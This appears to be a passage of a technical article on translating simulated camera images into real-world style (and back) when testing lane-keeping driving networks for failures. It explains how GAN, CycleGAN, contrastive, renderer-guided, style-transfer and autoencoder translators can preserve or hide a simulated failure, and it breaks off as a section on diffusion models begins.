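# Image translation between simulated and real camera views in failure testing

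## Why simulated camera failures are translated, and what must survive

Engineers usually test a camera-based driving system in a simulator before they test it on a track. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera and passes the image to the controller, the learned system under test, which turns images into driving commands. Rendered images differ from real ones in texture, light and noise, so a controller trained on real footage can fail in a simulator only because the images are unlike its training data. One way engineers try to address this is image translation, in which a learned model called a translator redraws an image from one domain in the style of another, for example a rendered frame in the style of the real camera. They then check whether the controller still fails on the redrawn images.

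*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports a clear case of the problem with a model car on an indoor track. The researchers trained DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network design that maps camera images directly to driving commands, on 50 laps of real driving. The network learned to keep to its lane and move sideways around obstacles. They then placed one obstacle on a turn and another just after it. The physical car finished all five runs, but in a simulated copy of the room, with the same network driving, the car left the road in all five.

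Each of those five runs is a simulated counterexample, a run in which the controller breaks a safety requirement in simulation. An engineer with only the simulator could explain them in two ways. The network may never have learned to steer around an obstacle on a bend, in which case the real car would leave the road too, or it may handle the bend well enough and have failed because the rendering was unfamiliar.

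The simulated car's motion could also explain the failures, since it turned left on a radius 0.81 m tighter than the real car's 1.79 m. To separate the motion from the images, Lambertenghi and colleagues had the physical car drive while the network received rendered images. The car still left the road in all five runs. When the network received real camera images with only selected virtual objects drawn in, the car finished every run. This points to the rendering, but rendering alone doesn't explain the failures, because the same network also finished all five simulated runs on an easier layout with the obstacles on straight segments. The unfamiliar images may use up a margin for error that the controller needs only on the bend.

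Finding this out took a physical car, a printed track and a motion-capture system. Engineers use translation to attempt the same swap of images in software before paying for a physical test. Even small physical tests are slow. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, estimated about five minutes per test with a model car on an 11-metre track, and they had to recharge the battery whenever it fell below 11.8 volts because a weaker battery impaired the driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a single layout for their two main scenarios because building several by hand was impractical. Engineers should fix the simulator if the rendering caused a failure, but if the bend caused it, they should book the track and probably collect more training data.

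The obstacle case was a false alarm, a failure that occurs in simulation but not in the real system. The opposite error is a missed failure, which occurs in the real system but does not show up in the simulated test. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found this error on a second track in another room, where the same network passed all three simulated runs but left the road in all three physical ones. They suspect that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid differences that the real camera picked up. In *Mind the Gap!*, the physical car failed under 25 of the 86 test conditions that the simulated car had passed. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the two environments, so this figure reflects differences between the networks as well as between the environments.

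Both errors come from the reality gap, the difference between what happens or is observed in simulation and in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of missed failures as false confidence. The size of the gap depends on the set-up. The model-car experiments used simple tracks and a simulator whose rendering was not fully photorealistic, which may have made the gap look larger than it would with an industrial simulator.

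The rule of thumb is to translate images towards the kind the network trained on. Sim-to-real translation makes simulator frames resemble real camera frames, for a controller trained on real images. Real-to-sim translation does the reverse, for a network trained in the simulator. The label "real" is sometimes used loosely. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) used the Udacity Jungle dataset as the real side of their lane-keeping experiments, although they say its images do not come from the real world.

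### Where the translator sits

A model-level test runs the network on fixed, separate images and measures its prediction error. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares this to unit testing in ordinary software. In a system-level test, the network drives the car, so its outputs determine the images it receives next. A typical system-level test for lane keeping places the car on a generated road with a start and an end, and fails if the car leaves the road.

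In a system-level test with sim-to-real translation, the translator sits between the renderer and the controller. Write $x_t$ for the state of the simulated world at step $t$, including the car's position, heading and speed. Each step then goes like this:

1. The simulator renders the camera view, $o_t = R(x_t)$.
2. The translator redraws it, giving $T(o_t)$.
3. The controller computes a command from the redrawn image, $u_t = C(T(o_t))$.
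4. The simulator's physics moves the car, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$, and the next step begins.

Without a translator, there is no second step and the command is $C(o_t)$. Amini and Nejati put their translators at that step, between the BeamNG driving simulator and four lane-keeping networks.

Translation changes only the image. The simulator still uses the true state to compute the physics and to check whether the car has left its lane. If the translator draws the lane line half a metre too far to the left, the controller may follow that line while the simulator records a departure from the original one. Translation also cannot correct a simulated car that turns too tightly.

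Translation also takes time, which matters less in a simulator than on a car. In Amini and Nejati's experiments, CycleGAN, a widely used translator that learns from unpaired images, needed 0.30 seconds per image, and a style-transfer method needed 4.69. Lambertenghi and colleagues' physical model car received a new command about every 0.05 seconds, so neither translator would have been fast enough for it. A simulator can run slower than real time. In Amini and Nejati's experiments, each simulated second took 1.94 seconds of computing without a translator, 2.72 with CycleGAN and 19.37 with style transfer.

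The second step must preserve whatever determines the correct command. For lane keeping, this means the shape of the road, the car's position and angle in the lane, and any obstacle it must avoid. Colours and textures can change freely. If $y(o)$ is the correct command for an image $o$, a faithful translator $T$ keeps $y(T(o)) = y(o)$, though the controller's own output may differ between $o$ and $T(o)$. This is difficult because translators generally don't learn from $y$. Amini and Nejati trained theirs on two collections of images without steering labels, so it had no direct information about which details determine the command.

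*Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) used two-way translation to train a lane-following controller. In one simulated frame the car had nearly driven off the road, a position that hardly occurred in the real footage, and the translator redrew the scene as something closer to ordinary real images. This was useful for training, because the frame kept its label, a strong steering correction, and the controller learned to recover. In a failure test, however, the controller would receive a more ordinary view while the car was at the edge of the road, so the test would no longer measure whether the controller can handle that position.

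### Replaying the frames or rerunning the scenario

Once a run has failed, there are two quite different things to do with a translator, and it's easy to confuse their results.

One method is to replay the recorded frames. The engineers translate each image $o_1, \dots, o_n$ from the failed run, feed it to the controller and compare $C(T(o_t))$ with $C(o_t)$. The controller's output does not move the car during a replay, so every frame still shows the view from the car's position in the original run. A replay therefore tests whether the translated frames cause the same error, and it can also show where the error started. Some controllers have a memory. Chauffeur, one of the networks in *Mind the Gap!*, computes its steering from 100 previous frames, so a replay has to translate the whole approach to the failure and not just the moment when the car crossed the line.

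A replay can mislead because its later frames may come from a drive that would not have happened with translated images. Suppose the raw images made the controller drift at frame 40, and by frame 60 the car is half off the road. The controller may also steer badly on the translated frame 60, because its training included few views from that position. If it had received translated images from the start, it might have stayed on course at frame 40 and never ended up there.

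To find out, the engineers have to rerun the scenario on the same road, from the same starting state, with the translator in the loop. The trajectory can now change, because the first command that differs puts the car in a slightly different place, the next rendered frame then differs too, and the runs diverge. Amini and Nejati did this with 100 random roads. They had each network drive each road once without a translator and once with each of three translators.

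Developers of generative simulators apply the same logic on a larger scale. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes an evaluation in which engineers swapped one source of sensor images for another but kept the traffic, physics and starting state of each scene fixed, so that they could trace differences in driving to the images. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model that generates camera views along whatever path the driving system chooses, whereas a replay would keep showing the recorded path. That model also builds on its own earlier frames, so a mistake in one image can carry over into the next. Translating one frame at a time is easier because the translator gets a fresh rendering from the car's true position at every step. Its mistakes can still accumulate, but only by affecting where the car goes.

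Research on model-level and system-level testing suggests how much a replay can tell you about a rerun, though it did not study translation. In the driving experiments of *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), large prediction errors on fixed images always led to severe safety violations when the network drove, but many violations that occurred in driving did not show up in the fixed-image tests. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) reports the same result for large errors, from experiments covering more than 700 scenarios. Small errors can add up as the car drifts, and a fixed set of images cannot show this. A large error that persists in a replay is therefore good evidence that the problem is still there, while a replay without large errors is only weak evidence that it has gone.

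A translated rerun can pass by chance. In one scenario of Lambertenghi and colleagues, a second driving system, which used a depth sensor instead of the camera, failed in four of eight physical runs. If a simulated scenario fails half the time, a single translated run will pass half the time even when the translator has changed nothing that matters. Five passes in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. It makes sense to repeat the untranslated run to see how reliably it fails before attributing a pass to translation.

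### Three levels of failure preservation

Failure preservation means that a scenario still breaks the same requirement, for the same reason, after translation. People can check this on a frame, on a run or against a physical test, but passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others.

The network's error on a frame $o_t$ is $|C(o_t) - y_t|$ before translation and $|C(T(o_t)) - y_t|$ after it, where $y_t$ is the correct command. The error survives if it stays large and in the same direction. Measuring it requires $y_t$ for a car that is already in trouble, and no human driver has supplied that command. Amini and Nejati had this problem because BeamNG provides no reference steering angle when a network is driving, so they built a conventional feedback controller to produce the labels.

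A low error after translation does not by itself show that the translation is good, because if a network does badly on the matching real photograph, a faithful translation should make it do badly too. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) took simulated frames with matching real photographs, 197 pairs for lane keeping and 1,064 for vehicle detection. They measured how far each network's behaviour on the simulated and translated versions departed from its behaviour on the real one. Their pairs came from general driving datasets, so this measures how well translation imitates real images overall. Checking a particular failure would need a real photograph of that failure, and simulation is used mainly because such photographs are usually unavailable.

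Translation should preserve the verdict of a test run, which depends on how the engineers define failure. Amini and Nejati counted a failure when at least half of the car was outside the lane. Stocco and colleagues used cross-track error, the vehicle's sideways distance from the line it should follow, with a limit just beyond the lane's border. They also distinguished cars that left the road for good from those that recovered. If translation turns a permanent departure into a brief one, the run still fails when any departure counts as a failure, but not when only permanent departures do. It's better to choose the definition before running the tests.

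Matching verdicts are also not enough to show that the failure is the same. When Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the depth-sensor system on the physical car, it failed in two of eight runs with simulated sensor data and four of eight with real data. The collision happened at a different obstacle and the lane departure on a different stretch of track, so as far as the locations show, none of the failures carried over, although the counts alone would suggest that half did. Even a failure at the same location can have a different cause after translation. If the translator erases the lane marking on the bend where the raw run failed, the car may leave the road there again because the marking is missing.

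The physical test is the hardest level, because the same controller must fail in the same way in the corresponding real scenario. Agreement on frames is a poor substitute for this test. Stocco and colleagues found no significant difference between the steering angles in simulated and physical driving, but the cross-track errors differed significantly. Someone who looked only at the steering would have concluded that the simulator was a good match.

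### What the verdicts mean together

With a pass or a fail from the raw simulation, the translated simulation and the physical test, there are eight possible outcomes.

| Raw simulation | Translated simulation | Physical test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail | A real failure that survived translation, provided that place and cause match |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | A false alarm that translation did not remove; the simulated physics, remaining differences in appearance or a translation error may be to blame |
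| Fail | Pass | Pass | A false alarm that translation removed |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | A real failure that translation hid |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | A missed failure that translation brought out |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | A false alarm that translation introduced, probably through an artifact |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | A failure that both simulated tests missed |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | No failure in any of the tests |

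An artifact is image content or structure that the translator added, removed or moved. The obstacle case from the start fails in the first column and passes in the third. Its verdict in the second column is unknown because Lambertenghi and colleagues did not run a translator on it.

Before the physical test, engineers have only the first two columns, and each combination of results in those columns matches two different rows. The difficult case is a fail that becomes a pass after translation. The original fail may have been a false alarm that translation corrected, making the physical test unnecessary, or a real failure that translation hid, in which case the test is still needed. Rerunning the scenario with the same translator won't distinguish between these, because it will probably make the same change again. Comparing the road before and after translation can help, as can physically testing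 at least a sample of the cases that changed from fail to pass.

This also affects how to choose a translator. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several methods in a simulated copy of its track. The best one cut the average route error of a controller trained on real images from 28.0 to 13.1 cm, which suggests that much of the original error came from the simulator's appearance. Choosing a translator by how well the controller drives is sensible when the goal is realistic training data, as it was there. In failure testing, though, that criterion would reward a translator for hiding real failures as much as for removing false ones.

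Realistic images don't solve these problems, because a street can still look realistic with one car missing. Lambertenghi and Stocco point out that translators can leave out objects and still produce images that look realistic to people. They also tested 13 established measures of image quality and found that these did not consistently track how the networks behaved.

Visual inspection can also underestimate a translator's effect. Images from Amini and Nejati's own translator looked close to the original rendering, so a person viewing single frames would probably have said that it did very little. Yet the images were measurably closer to the training images and changed how the networks drove.

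Human inspection can still catch gross errors. Amini and Nejati had a third party inspect the translated images from their fixed-image tests, and all the images passed. An image counted as invalid if the road or the vehicles were missing, or too malformed for a person to assign a steering angle or pick out the vehicles. This is a reasonable check for broken images, but it does not require the steering angle to stay the same. A sharp bend redrawn as a gentle one would pass, and the controller would have an easier road to drive.

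## Translation with adversarial networks

A translator's training objective largely determines whether it will redraw a sharp bend as a gentle one. The best-known translators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

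In their version, the generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. If $r$ is a real image and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, training aims for

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{r}[\log D(r)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training the discriminator pushes this value up, and training the generator pushes it down. If the discriminator gives 0.9 to every real image and 0.1 to every generated one, the value is about −0.21. If the best it can do is give every image 0.5, the value is $-\log 4$, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value a generator can reach against the best possible discriminator.

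Developers alternate between updating the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images and updating the generator with the discriminator held fixed. The generator's update uses the discriminator's gradients to work out which pixel changes would raise the score. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021), in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, give sensor noise as an example. If real photographs contain noise and rendered images don't, the discriminator soon treats noise as a sign of a real image, and the generator starts adding it without anyone having to write a noise model.

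For a fixed generator, the best discriminator scores an image as $p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{gen}})$, where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the image's frequencies among real and generated images. An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones scores 0.75. The score depends only on these frequencies, so a generator can reach the best possible loss by producing each image as often as it occurs among the real ones. To turn a GAN into a translator, developers feed the generator a simulator frame instead of noise, but the loss doesn't specify which frame should become which photograph. A generator could turn a left bend into a right bend without penalty, as long as its output contained the right proportion of each. Translators differ mainly in what their developers add to prevent this.

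### Paired images: pix2pix

The most direct remedy is to give the translator the right answer. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) did this with pix2pix, which they described in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Write $s$ for a simulator frame, $r$ for the real photograph of the same scene and $T$ for the translator. The discriminator now receives two images at once, the simulator frame together with either its photograph or its translation:

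$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,r}[\log D(s, r)] + \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log(1 - D(s, T(s)))].$$

This is a conditional adversarial loss, because the discriminator judges the output given the input. A second term, the L1 loss, adds up the absolute differences between the translation and the photograph, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \mathbb{E}_{s,r}\,\lVert r - T(s)\rVert_1.$$

The translator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cGAN}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{L1}$, with $\lambda = 100$ in the original work. The L1 term alone gives blurry images, because when several pixel values are plausible, a value in the middle minimises the expected error. The adversarial term sharpens the images, but when used alone it introduced visual artifacts in some applications.

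Isola and colleagues measured the contribution of each term by generating street scenes from label maps, images that give the class of each pixel, such as road, car or building. They ran a standard segmentation network on the generated photographs and measured the percentage of pixels it assigned to the class in the label map. The L1 loss alone scored 42 percent and both terms together scored 66, against 80 for real photographs. Training without the L1 term and with a discriminator that could not see the input map scored only 22 percent, because the generator collapsed and produced nearly the same street whatever map it received.

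Pairs are hard to find because the simulator frame and the photograph have to show the same place from the same position, with the same vehicles. For vehicle detection, Lambertenghi and Stocco could use KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and vKITTI, a virtual copy of part of it. vKITTI's creators worked out the positions of objects from the recordings, but they placed trees, buildings and secondary roads by hand. If a tree's position differs slightly between the two images, the L1 loss trains the translator to move or blur the tree.

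Label maps offer a way around this. Each hand-labelled real photograph forms a pair with its map, and most simulators can output the same kind of map for any scene. The translator then generates a street image from the map alone. This keeps the outlines of objects but discards the rendered detail inside them, and the labelling is expensive. It also works badly when the scenes are laid out differently from the training photographs. Richter and colleagues gave maps from the game Grand Theft Auto V to SPADE, a later method of this kind trained on German city streets. The results scored 77 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, worse than the unmodified game frames, which scored 41.

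Even with perfect pairs, the L1 loss gives little weight to small features. A lane line 2 pixels wide and 100 pixels long covers about 0.3 percent of a 256 by 256 image. If erasing it changes each of those pixels by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rises by less than 0.002. The discriminator may still penalise the missing line, but only if it has learned that a line in the input should appear in the output. The pix2pix generator also helps because it is a U-Net, a network with direct connections between its early and late layers. These connections let edges pass through without being compressed into a small summary, which makes it easy for the network to keep an edge in place but doesn't force it to.

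### CycleGAN and the round trip

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, removed the need for pairs. Their method, CycleGAN, needs only a collection of simulator frames and a collection of real photographs, with no information about which belongs with which. It trains two translators at once, $T$ from simulator to real and $B$ back from real to simulator, each with its own discriminator:

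$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(T, D_r) = \mathbb{E}_{r}[\log D_r(r)] + \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log(1 - D_r(T(s)))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(B, D_s) = \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log D_s(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{r}[\log(1 - D_s(B(r)))]$$

The cycle loss links them by requiring that an image survive the trip to the other domain and back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\lVert B(T(s)) - s\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert T(B(r)) - r\rVert_1.$$

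The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$, with $\lambda = 10$. In practice Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

A simulator frame $s$ might show a left bend with smooth grey asphalt and a clean white line. $T$ redraws the frame, perhaps with grainier asphalt and a duller line, and $D_r$ scores the result, $T(s)$, in overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels. $B$ then redraws $T(s)$ in simulator style, and the cycle loss compares this second redrawing with $s$. After training, engineers keep $T$ and can discard the rest. The controller receives $T(s)$, which the cycle loss does not compare with any other image.

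A strip of five pixels across the road shows why this matters. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the simulator frame is asphalt at 0.2 with a lane line at 0.9 in the middle:

| | Faithful translator | Translator that moves the line |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator strip $s$ | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Translated strip $T(s)$ | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 |
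| Strip after the return, $B(T(s))$ | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Cycle loss on this strip | 0.1 | 0 |

The faithful translator leaves the line where it was, but its reverse translator makes the line slightly too dark, giving a loss of 0.1. The other translator moves the line one pixel to the right, and its reverse translator moves it back exactly, so the worse translation has a loss of zero. The second half of the cycle loss, which starts from a real image, doesn't penalize the shift either, because the line would move left and then right again.

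The discriminator might detect an error if every line in the translated images were too far to the right. It would have no such evidence if $T$ mirrored every image and the two collections contained equal numbers of left and right bends. All the losses could then be at their minimum even though every steering command based on the translated images had the wrong sign.

A real CycleGAN is unlikely to mirror a road. Zhu and colleagues had little success with tasks that required a change of shape. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, the network made minimal changes to the input, possibly because its generator was designed for changes of appearance. This tendency to make small changes probably protects road geometry more than the cycle loss does. But when translating street photographs into label maps, CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, a mistake that the reverse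 translator can undo perfectly. A generator can also hide information about the original in patterns too faint to see, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the content is visible in $T(s)$.

The cycle loss is still useful. Without it, the photograph-to-map translator produced the same map for every photograph. That map got 53 percent of pixels right on average because city streets look alike. The full method got 58 percent, and pix2pix, which trains on paired images, got 85 percent. A translator for driving scenes can therefore score fairly well on average even if its output doesn't depend on the scene in front of the car.

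CycleGAN has an optional fourth ingredient, the identity loss. It asks each translator to leave an image alone if that image is already in the target style:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\lVert T(r) - r\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\lVert B(s) - s\rVert_1.$$

Zhu and colleagues added the identity loss because their translator often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. The adversarial and cycle losses allow this, since a change of tint is easy to reverse. The identity loss would also penalise a translator that moved the line in every image, but developers compute it for $T$ on real photographs only. A network that can tell photographs from renderings could therefore leave the photographs unchanged and still move the line in simulator frames.

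### Shared codes and matching patches

Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) took a different approach, called UNIT, to the same problem in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. They assumed that a simulator frame and the matching photograph show the same underlying scene, which a short list of numbers, the latent code, can describe. Each domain has an encoder that turns its images into codes and a decoder that generates images from codes. To translate a simulator frame, engineers encode it with the simulator encoder and decode it with the photograph decoder.

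Each encoder and decoder pair forms a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress an image into a slightly noisy code and reconstruct the image from it. The two encoders share their last layers, and the two decoders share their first layers. *GANtruth* (2018), which proposes a translation method for driving scenes, describes this sharing as a way to keep the code's meaning the same in both domains. UNIT adds the reconstruction losses to the adversarial losses and a cycle loss. If matching images have the same code, translating an image to the other domain and back must recover it, but an image can also be recovered without a shared code.

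Liu and colleagues acknowledged that sharing layers does not by itself guarantee correspondence. Without pairs, the network never learns directly which two images should have the same code, and even the same code can decode into two unrelated images. They relied on adversarial training to align the codes. Another drawback for testing is that UNIT draws the code at random around the encoder's estimate. Unless engineers switch the noise off, the same frame can produce slightly different images on two runs, so a failure near the limit could appear in one run but not the other.

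Contrastive translation does compare the output with its own input. Park, Efros and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, on the principle that each patch of the output should reflect the content of the patch at the same position in the input. Take the features $v$ of one output patch, the features $v^+$ of the input patch at the same position, and the features $v^-_n$ of other patches from that input. The loss is

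$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v, v^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v, v^+)/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(\mathrm{sim}(v, v^-_n)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant, usually 0.07. Suppose an output patch containing a lane line has a similarity of 0.9 to its own input patch and 0.5 to each of 255 others. The loss is then about 0.6. If the translator moves the line elsewhere and leaves bare asphalt, the similarity to the original patch might drop to 0.5 as well, and the loss rises to about 5.5.

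Han, Shoeiby and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, extended this to translation in both directions, with a separate encoder for each domain. Their method, DCLGAN, combines adversarial, contrastive and identity losses and has no cycle loss. They argue that the cycle loss is too restrictive because it requires a one-to-one match between the domains, which stops translators from changing shapes. Being able to change shapes helps when turning cats into dogs but may not help with lane keeping, where the shape of the road should stay the same.

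The contrastive loss can also miss errors, because it compares learned features rather than positions in metres. A line that moves slightly within a patch may hardly change those features. The results depend on the training images too. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) reports that contrastive translation still turns one kind of object into another when the two collections contain different proportions of each.

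Pahk, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System*, reduced this risk by collecting real and simulated images on a test track and its virtual copy, driving at 30 km/h in the same lane. They trained on 6,929 real frames and 5,498 from CARLA, an open driving simulator. The two sets were so alike that the generator might collapse, so they used a variant of DCLGAN with an extra loss to prevent this. Before using the translator in driving tests, they also had to tune the weight of the contrastive term to stop it from distorting the lane.

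### Using the renderer's own data

The methods so far use only the simulator's finished frame, although the simulator also has exact information about what is in it. Many renderers first compute intermediate images called G-buffers, which store each pixel's depth, the direction its surface faces (the normal), its material and its lighting. Richter and colleagues extracted these from Grand Theft Auto V and fed them to a translator together with the finished frame.

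A separate network encodes the buffers in different streams for different classes of object, so it can process a vehicle's buffers differently from the sky's. The encoded buffers then scale and shift the translator's internal features at each position. The training loss combines LPIPS with an adversarial loss. LPIPS measures how far the output differs from the input in the features of a pretrained vision network, and penalizing this difference limits changes to the frame's structure. The adversarial loss uses discriminators that also receive a label map, so they can test whether a pixel labelled as road looks like real road. A pretrained network labels the real photographs, so nobody has to annotate them by hand.

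Two changes to the training images address differences in layout. The top of the frame shows sky more often in the game and trees more often in the German street photographs. A discriminator could use this difference to identify the real images, and the generator would then learn to add trees to the sky. Earlier methods showed the discriminator 30 to 50 percent of an image at a time. Richter and colleagues reduced this to about 7 percent and matched game patches with real patches of similar content, so that the discriminator compared road with road, for example.

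In a test with 500 frames and 50,000 comparisons, crowd workers consistently judged the results more realistic than those of every other method. The structure of the scenes stayed close to the original, but the translator made cars glossier, parched hills green and asphalt smoother. Smoother asphalt would be harmless for a controller that uses only the lane lines. But if the original failure came from a crack or a dark patch on the road, the translator might remove the cause.

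*CARLA2Real* (2024) applies this method to CARLA at about 13 frames per second and can match the style of KITTI or two other sets of street photographs. CARLA supplies the object labels directly. Photographs have no G-buffers, so using the method to translate real frames into simulator style would require estimating them first.

### Style transfer and SAEVAE

Neural style transfer is older than any of these translators and has no discriminator. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until it matched the content of one image and the style of another. Both comparisons use the features of a network already trained to recognise objects. For content, the method compares features in a deep layer, which describe objects and their arrangement without fixing the exact pixels. For style, it compares Gram matrices,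 with entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. The sum runs over all positions, so shuffling the positions leaves it unchanged, and the style term contains no information about where anything is. Only the content term keeps the road in place. The total loss is $\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$, and Gatys and colleagues set $\alpha/\beta$ to a thousandth or less for their published images.

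Style transfer needs only a pretrained network and one real photograph. The result depends heavily on the photograph, and one that suits a straight road may give odd colours on a bend. The method also runs a new optimisation for every frame, which is why it was so slow in Amini and Nejati's experiments.

Their own translator, SAEVAE, was an attempt to avoid both this delay and the difficulty of training two GANs at once. They first trained a VAE on real images and froze it. Such a network reconstructs images like its training data well and other images badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a measure of how unreal an image looks. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder $F_S$, on simulator frames with the loss

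$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert F_S(s) - s\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert F_V^*(F_S(s)) - F_S(s)\rVert_1,$$

where $F_V^*$ is the frozen VAE. The first term keeps the output close to the input, and the second pulls it towards images that the VAE can reproduce. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. During a test only $F_S$ runs.

For the five-pixel strip from the CycleGAN example, the first term is 0.9 for the faithful translation and 1.7 for the one that moves the line. SAEVAE therefore penalises the moved line directly, which the cycle loss did not. It also penalises a faithful change of style, by 0.9, which explains why its images stay so close to the original rendering. The second term could cause trouble in failure tests because a frozen VAE will probably reproduce an unusual obstacle badly if the real training images contained nothing like it. The translator can then lower its loss by making the obstacle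 less distinct.

| Method | Training data | What ties the output to its input | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | Matched pairs, or labelled photographs | The matching photograph | Small details, and scenes unlike the pairs |
| CycleGAN | Two unpaired collections | The round trip | Any change that the reverse translator can undo |
| UNIT | Two unpaired collections | A shared code and the round trip | What each decoder draws from a code |
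| DCLGAN | Two unpaired collections | Features of patches at the same position | Shifts within a patch, and swaps when the collections differ in content |
| Renderer-guided enhancement | Frames with G-buffers and labels, plus unpaired photographs | LPIPS distance, with the buffers as a guide | Surface texture, gloss, vegetation |
| Neural style transfer | One style image and a pretrained network | Deep features of the input | Exact pixels and fine geometry |
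| SAEVAE | Two unpaired collections | Pixel distance | Small or unusual objects |

None of these losses guarantees that a translated frame keeps the content of the original. Style transfer minimises its loss afresh on every frame, but the other methods apply their losses only during training. If a simulated failure looks unlike anything in the training frames, these methods may alter it during a test, because no loss then constrains their output.

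Some robotics researchers have included the robot's task in the translator's training. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026) describes GraspGAN, a translator for robot arms that replaced the cycle loss with a network predicting whether a grasp would succeed. A driving version could require that the correct steering angle stay the same after translation. The steering labels would have to come from the simulator's geometry. If they came from the controller under test, the translator might learn to produce images on which that controller drives well.

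### Which methods are still in use

pix2pix now serves mostly as a point of comparison. The translator that beat it in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* was a plain U-Net trained on 2,559 aligned pairs, using only the L1 loss and random changes to the colour and lighting of the input. With good pairs on a small track, the discriminator may not be worth the trouble.

Researchers still train CycleGAN, which is almost ten years old. *Now You See That* (2026), a study of walking robots, used it only for evaluation, to add realistic flaws to simulated depth images, which is close to its role in failure testing. With about two hours of real recordings, CycleGAN reduced the distance between simulated and real images from 67.2 to 23.4 on FID, a standard measure that compares the feature statistics of two image collections. *World Translation* (2026) applies CycleGAN to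 compact codes of the simulator's state instead of images and writes the result back into the simulator, which changes both how the simulated system moves and what it observes.

Work on photorealism for games continues with *REGEN* (2025) and *HyPER-GAN* (2026), both designed to run in real time. UNIT and the original form of style transfer now seem to matter mainly as the basis for later methods.

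Some developers now avoid translation altogether. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi and Carste, 2026) rebuilds a recorded street with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs fitted to photographs. It then renders new camera views from this reconstruction. On one real urban route, a driving model behaved more as it had in reality with these views than with CARLA's own rendering. The method needs a recording of the street, so it can't show a road that exists only in the simulator.

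GANs are still used alongside newer image translation methods. *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* introduces MANGO, which combines a GAN with a contrastive loss based on object labels. The paper describes GANs as competitive with the best diffusion models for image translation.

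## Translation with diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. This is slower than a GAN translator, which redraws a frame in one pass, but it gives engineers several places to feed in the simulator frame. Each has its own setting for how closely the output has to follow that frame.

Developers train such a model by adding noise to images and teaching a network to remove it. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralSRender*, use one of the simplest rules for adding it:

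$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

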